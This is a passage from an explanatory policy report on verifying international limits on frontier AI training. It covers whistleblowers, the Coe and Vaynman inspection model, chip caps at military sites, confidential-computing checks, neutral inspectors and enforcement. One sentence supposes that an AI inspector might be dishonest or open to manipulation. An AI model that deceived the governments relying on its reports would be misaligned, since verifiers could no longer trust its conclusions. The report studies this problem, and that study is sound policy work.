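Training a frontier model has usually taken hundreds of people, any of whom might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding those at Microsoft, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. A treaty could give such people regular private meetings with inspectors, anonymous ways to report, and asylum if they exposed a violation by their own government. Domestic laws such as California's, which don't protect staff who warn foreign officials, would also have to change.

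A government could still limit a secret project to a few trusted people and watch them closely. AI may also reduce the number of people a project needs, which would leave fewer potential witnesses.

Intelligence agencies can monitor a state without its consent, and MIRI's draft expressly relies on them to help find chips. But they often can't publish what they know without exposing a source. Countries with weaker agencies might have to trust the United States and China to watch each other. Each has a strong interest in catching the other, though both might overlook a violation by a friendly country.

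### Why inspections can make a state less safe

Most of these methods work better the more a state reveals, but a state that isn't cheating may still have good reasons for secrecy. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is the main obstacle to limits on weapons, because inspections good enough to catch cheating may also expose secrets that would help the inspecting side in a war or an arms race.

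Their clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The inspections that could have proved Iraq's innocence would therefore have endangered Saddam, and American officials took his resistance as evidence of guilt.

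In their model, one state might arm secretly and another watches it. Let t be the chance that the watching state detects a secret effort in a given period, before the effort succeeds. The first state will keep the agreement if

d × [s + t × (1 − s)] × V ≥ d × s × G − c.

Here s is the chance that the secret effort succeeds in that period, c is its cost, and d is the discount factor. G is what the cheating state would gain from success, and V is the total value of the agreement to the two states, both compared with having no agreement. The left side is the most that the state can expect to lose if its cheating is discovered, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

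Suppose V is 10, G is 40, c is 1 and d is 0.99. Then t must be at least 22% if a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, and at least 62% if that chance is 20%. An agreement on a technology that advances quickly therefore needs closer monitoring than one on battleships, which took years to build.

Monitoring also has a maximum level, above which inspections would reveal so much that the watching state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement. According to Coe and Vaynman, an agreement with inspections is feasible only if the minimum needed to deter cheating is no higher than this maximum. If deterrence required a t of 62% but inspections became dangerous above 50%, the two states would fail to reach an agreement even though both would prefer one.

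States don't need inspections if each can see enough of what the others are doing from outside. The great powers limited large warships between the world wars because spies and newspapers could follow the ships' construction, but they failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how poorly prepared it was.

### Model weights and military computing

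States can safely allow only limited monitoring of AI models because model weights can be copied. A foreign inspector who visits a missile factory may learn how to attack it, but one who copies a model's weights has the model itself. Checks that don't require access to the weights, such as counting chips or measuring electricity use, are much safer for the inspected state but reveal less about what the model can do.

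Commercial data centres should be easier to inspect than military ones because they hold fewer state secrets. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites for this reason. This separation is harder if armed forces rent computing from the companies that run commercial data centres. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the wider dilemma of states that want to restrain the military uses of this kind of technology without giving up its civilian ones.

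A treaty that exempted military computing would leave every state a place to carry out forbidden training, but few states would sign one that opened their military computers to foreign inspectors. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with a similar problem by monitoring civilian nuclear plants closely and leaving some military bases alone. Coe and Vaynman defend that choice, arguing that full access might have been too dangerous for Iran to accept and that partial access may have been enough.

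For AI, the parties could limit the number of chips at military sites without asking what the chips were doing. About 7,900 H100-class chips, running at 40% of their maximum speed, would take a year to reach 10^26 operations, so a limit below that number would prevent the sites from reaching that threshold within a year. If the threshold were 10^24, the limit would fall to about 79 chips, which the armed forces of a major power would probably not accept.

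### Privacy-preserving checks and neutral inspectors

The United States and the Soviet Union got around the same problem in the 1980s. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any missile site at any time, then realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed more limited inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

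AI researchers hope to do something similar with confidential computing, in which both sides approve a program and a secure chip runs it on data that neither can read. The program could test a secret model and report only "pass" or "fail". Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this kind of evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

A trial among friendly organisations shows that the idea can work, but a rival state would try much harder to break it. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security device that had a high security certification. If existing AI chips are not secure enough, Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Chinese officials might also suspect that an American-designed chip was sending information to the US government.

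Separate monitoring devices would avoid some of these difficulties, because they can be simple enough for both sides to take apart. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a group of AI chips and the outside world without using a processor that both sides must trust. The recordings would provide evidence of how declared chips were used, but would not reveal undeclared chips.

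Neutral inspectors would be more flexible than a device that answers a fixed question. If they reported only whether a state was complying, they could in theory see everything without helping that state's rival. Both states would have to believe that the inspectors were impartial and included no spies, which Iraq's experience gives them reason to doubt. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live at the site and have limited contact with home, but AI experts might be hard to recruit on those terms.

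Another proposal is an AI inspector that could read all the secrets and report only its conclusions. But both governments would have to be sure that it was honest and that nobody could manipulate it, and evaluators can't yet establish that for any advanced model.

Political conditions may determine how much monitoring rivals will accept. In a 2026 book, Vaynman finds that uncertainty from domestic changes, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. States that previously expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. If the United States and China follow that pattern, an opportunity for an agreement could come suddenly, so it would help to have tested verification methods beforehand.

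### What disclosure law supplies and what a treaty would add

Existing laws already make companies produce some of the evidence that verifiers would need.

| What verifiers need | What existing law supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| List of chips and data centres | Little, though the EU requires developers to document the compute used for each model | A full declaration by each state |
| Records of training | EU notices for models above 10^25 operations, and technical documents | A foreign verifier's right to test the records |
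| Checks inside companies | Outside audits in Illinois from 2028, and the European Commission's power to examine models | Equivalent checks in other countries |
| Witnesses | Some protection for staff who warn their own authorities | Protection for those who speak to foreign inspectors |
| Penalties | Fines on companies | Consequences for a state that cheats |

Export controls offer another starting point, because American officials already have reason to check where restricted AI chips end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes methods such as remote video inspections of data centres and audits of the capacity cloud companies provide to customers. It argues that export controls would be a good place to test methods for a later treaty. But a foreign buyer may accept such checks because it wants the chips, and the United States doesn't have to open its own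 data centres in return.

Only an agreement between states could make that access reciprocal. Each government would bind itself to admit the other's inspectors, or neutral ones, on the same terms. Smaller countries would also need rights, at least to see the inspectors' conclusions, or they would have to rely on the word of the two largest AI powers.

The parties would also need common definitions. The data centre in the example could appear to have either 0.8 × 10^26 or 2.9 × 10^26 unexplained operations, depending on how inspectors measured its chips' speed and counted repeated calculations. If states used different methods, they could submit accurate declarations and still accuse each other of cheating.

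Enforcing agreed consequences for violations may be the hardest part, and detection is unlikely to deter violations if governments ignore the findings. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States (NIPP, 2026) argues that Washington tends to avoid confronting violations to protect the arms-control process, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that enforcement remains difficult during geopolitical tensions, even where bodies such as the IAEA can verify compliance.

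Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence with gradually more severe steps: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause at the site and partial penalties. The parties could make the early steps automatic, so that a government reluctant to spoil relations could not block them. Those steps would have to be mild, such as an extra inspection rather than sanctions, because honest operators will sometimes fail a check. If 2% of honest quarterly declarations left a suspicious gap, a country with 50 declared sites would average one false alarm a quarter.
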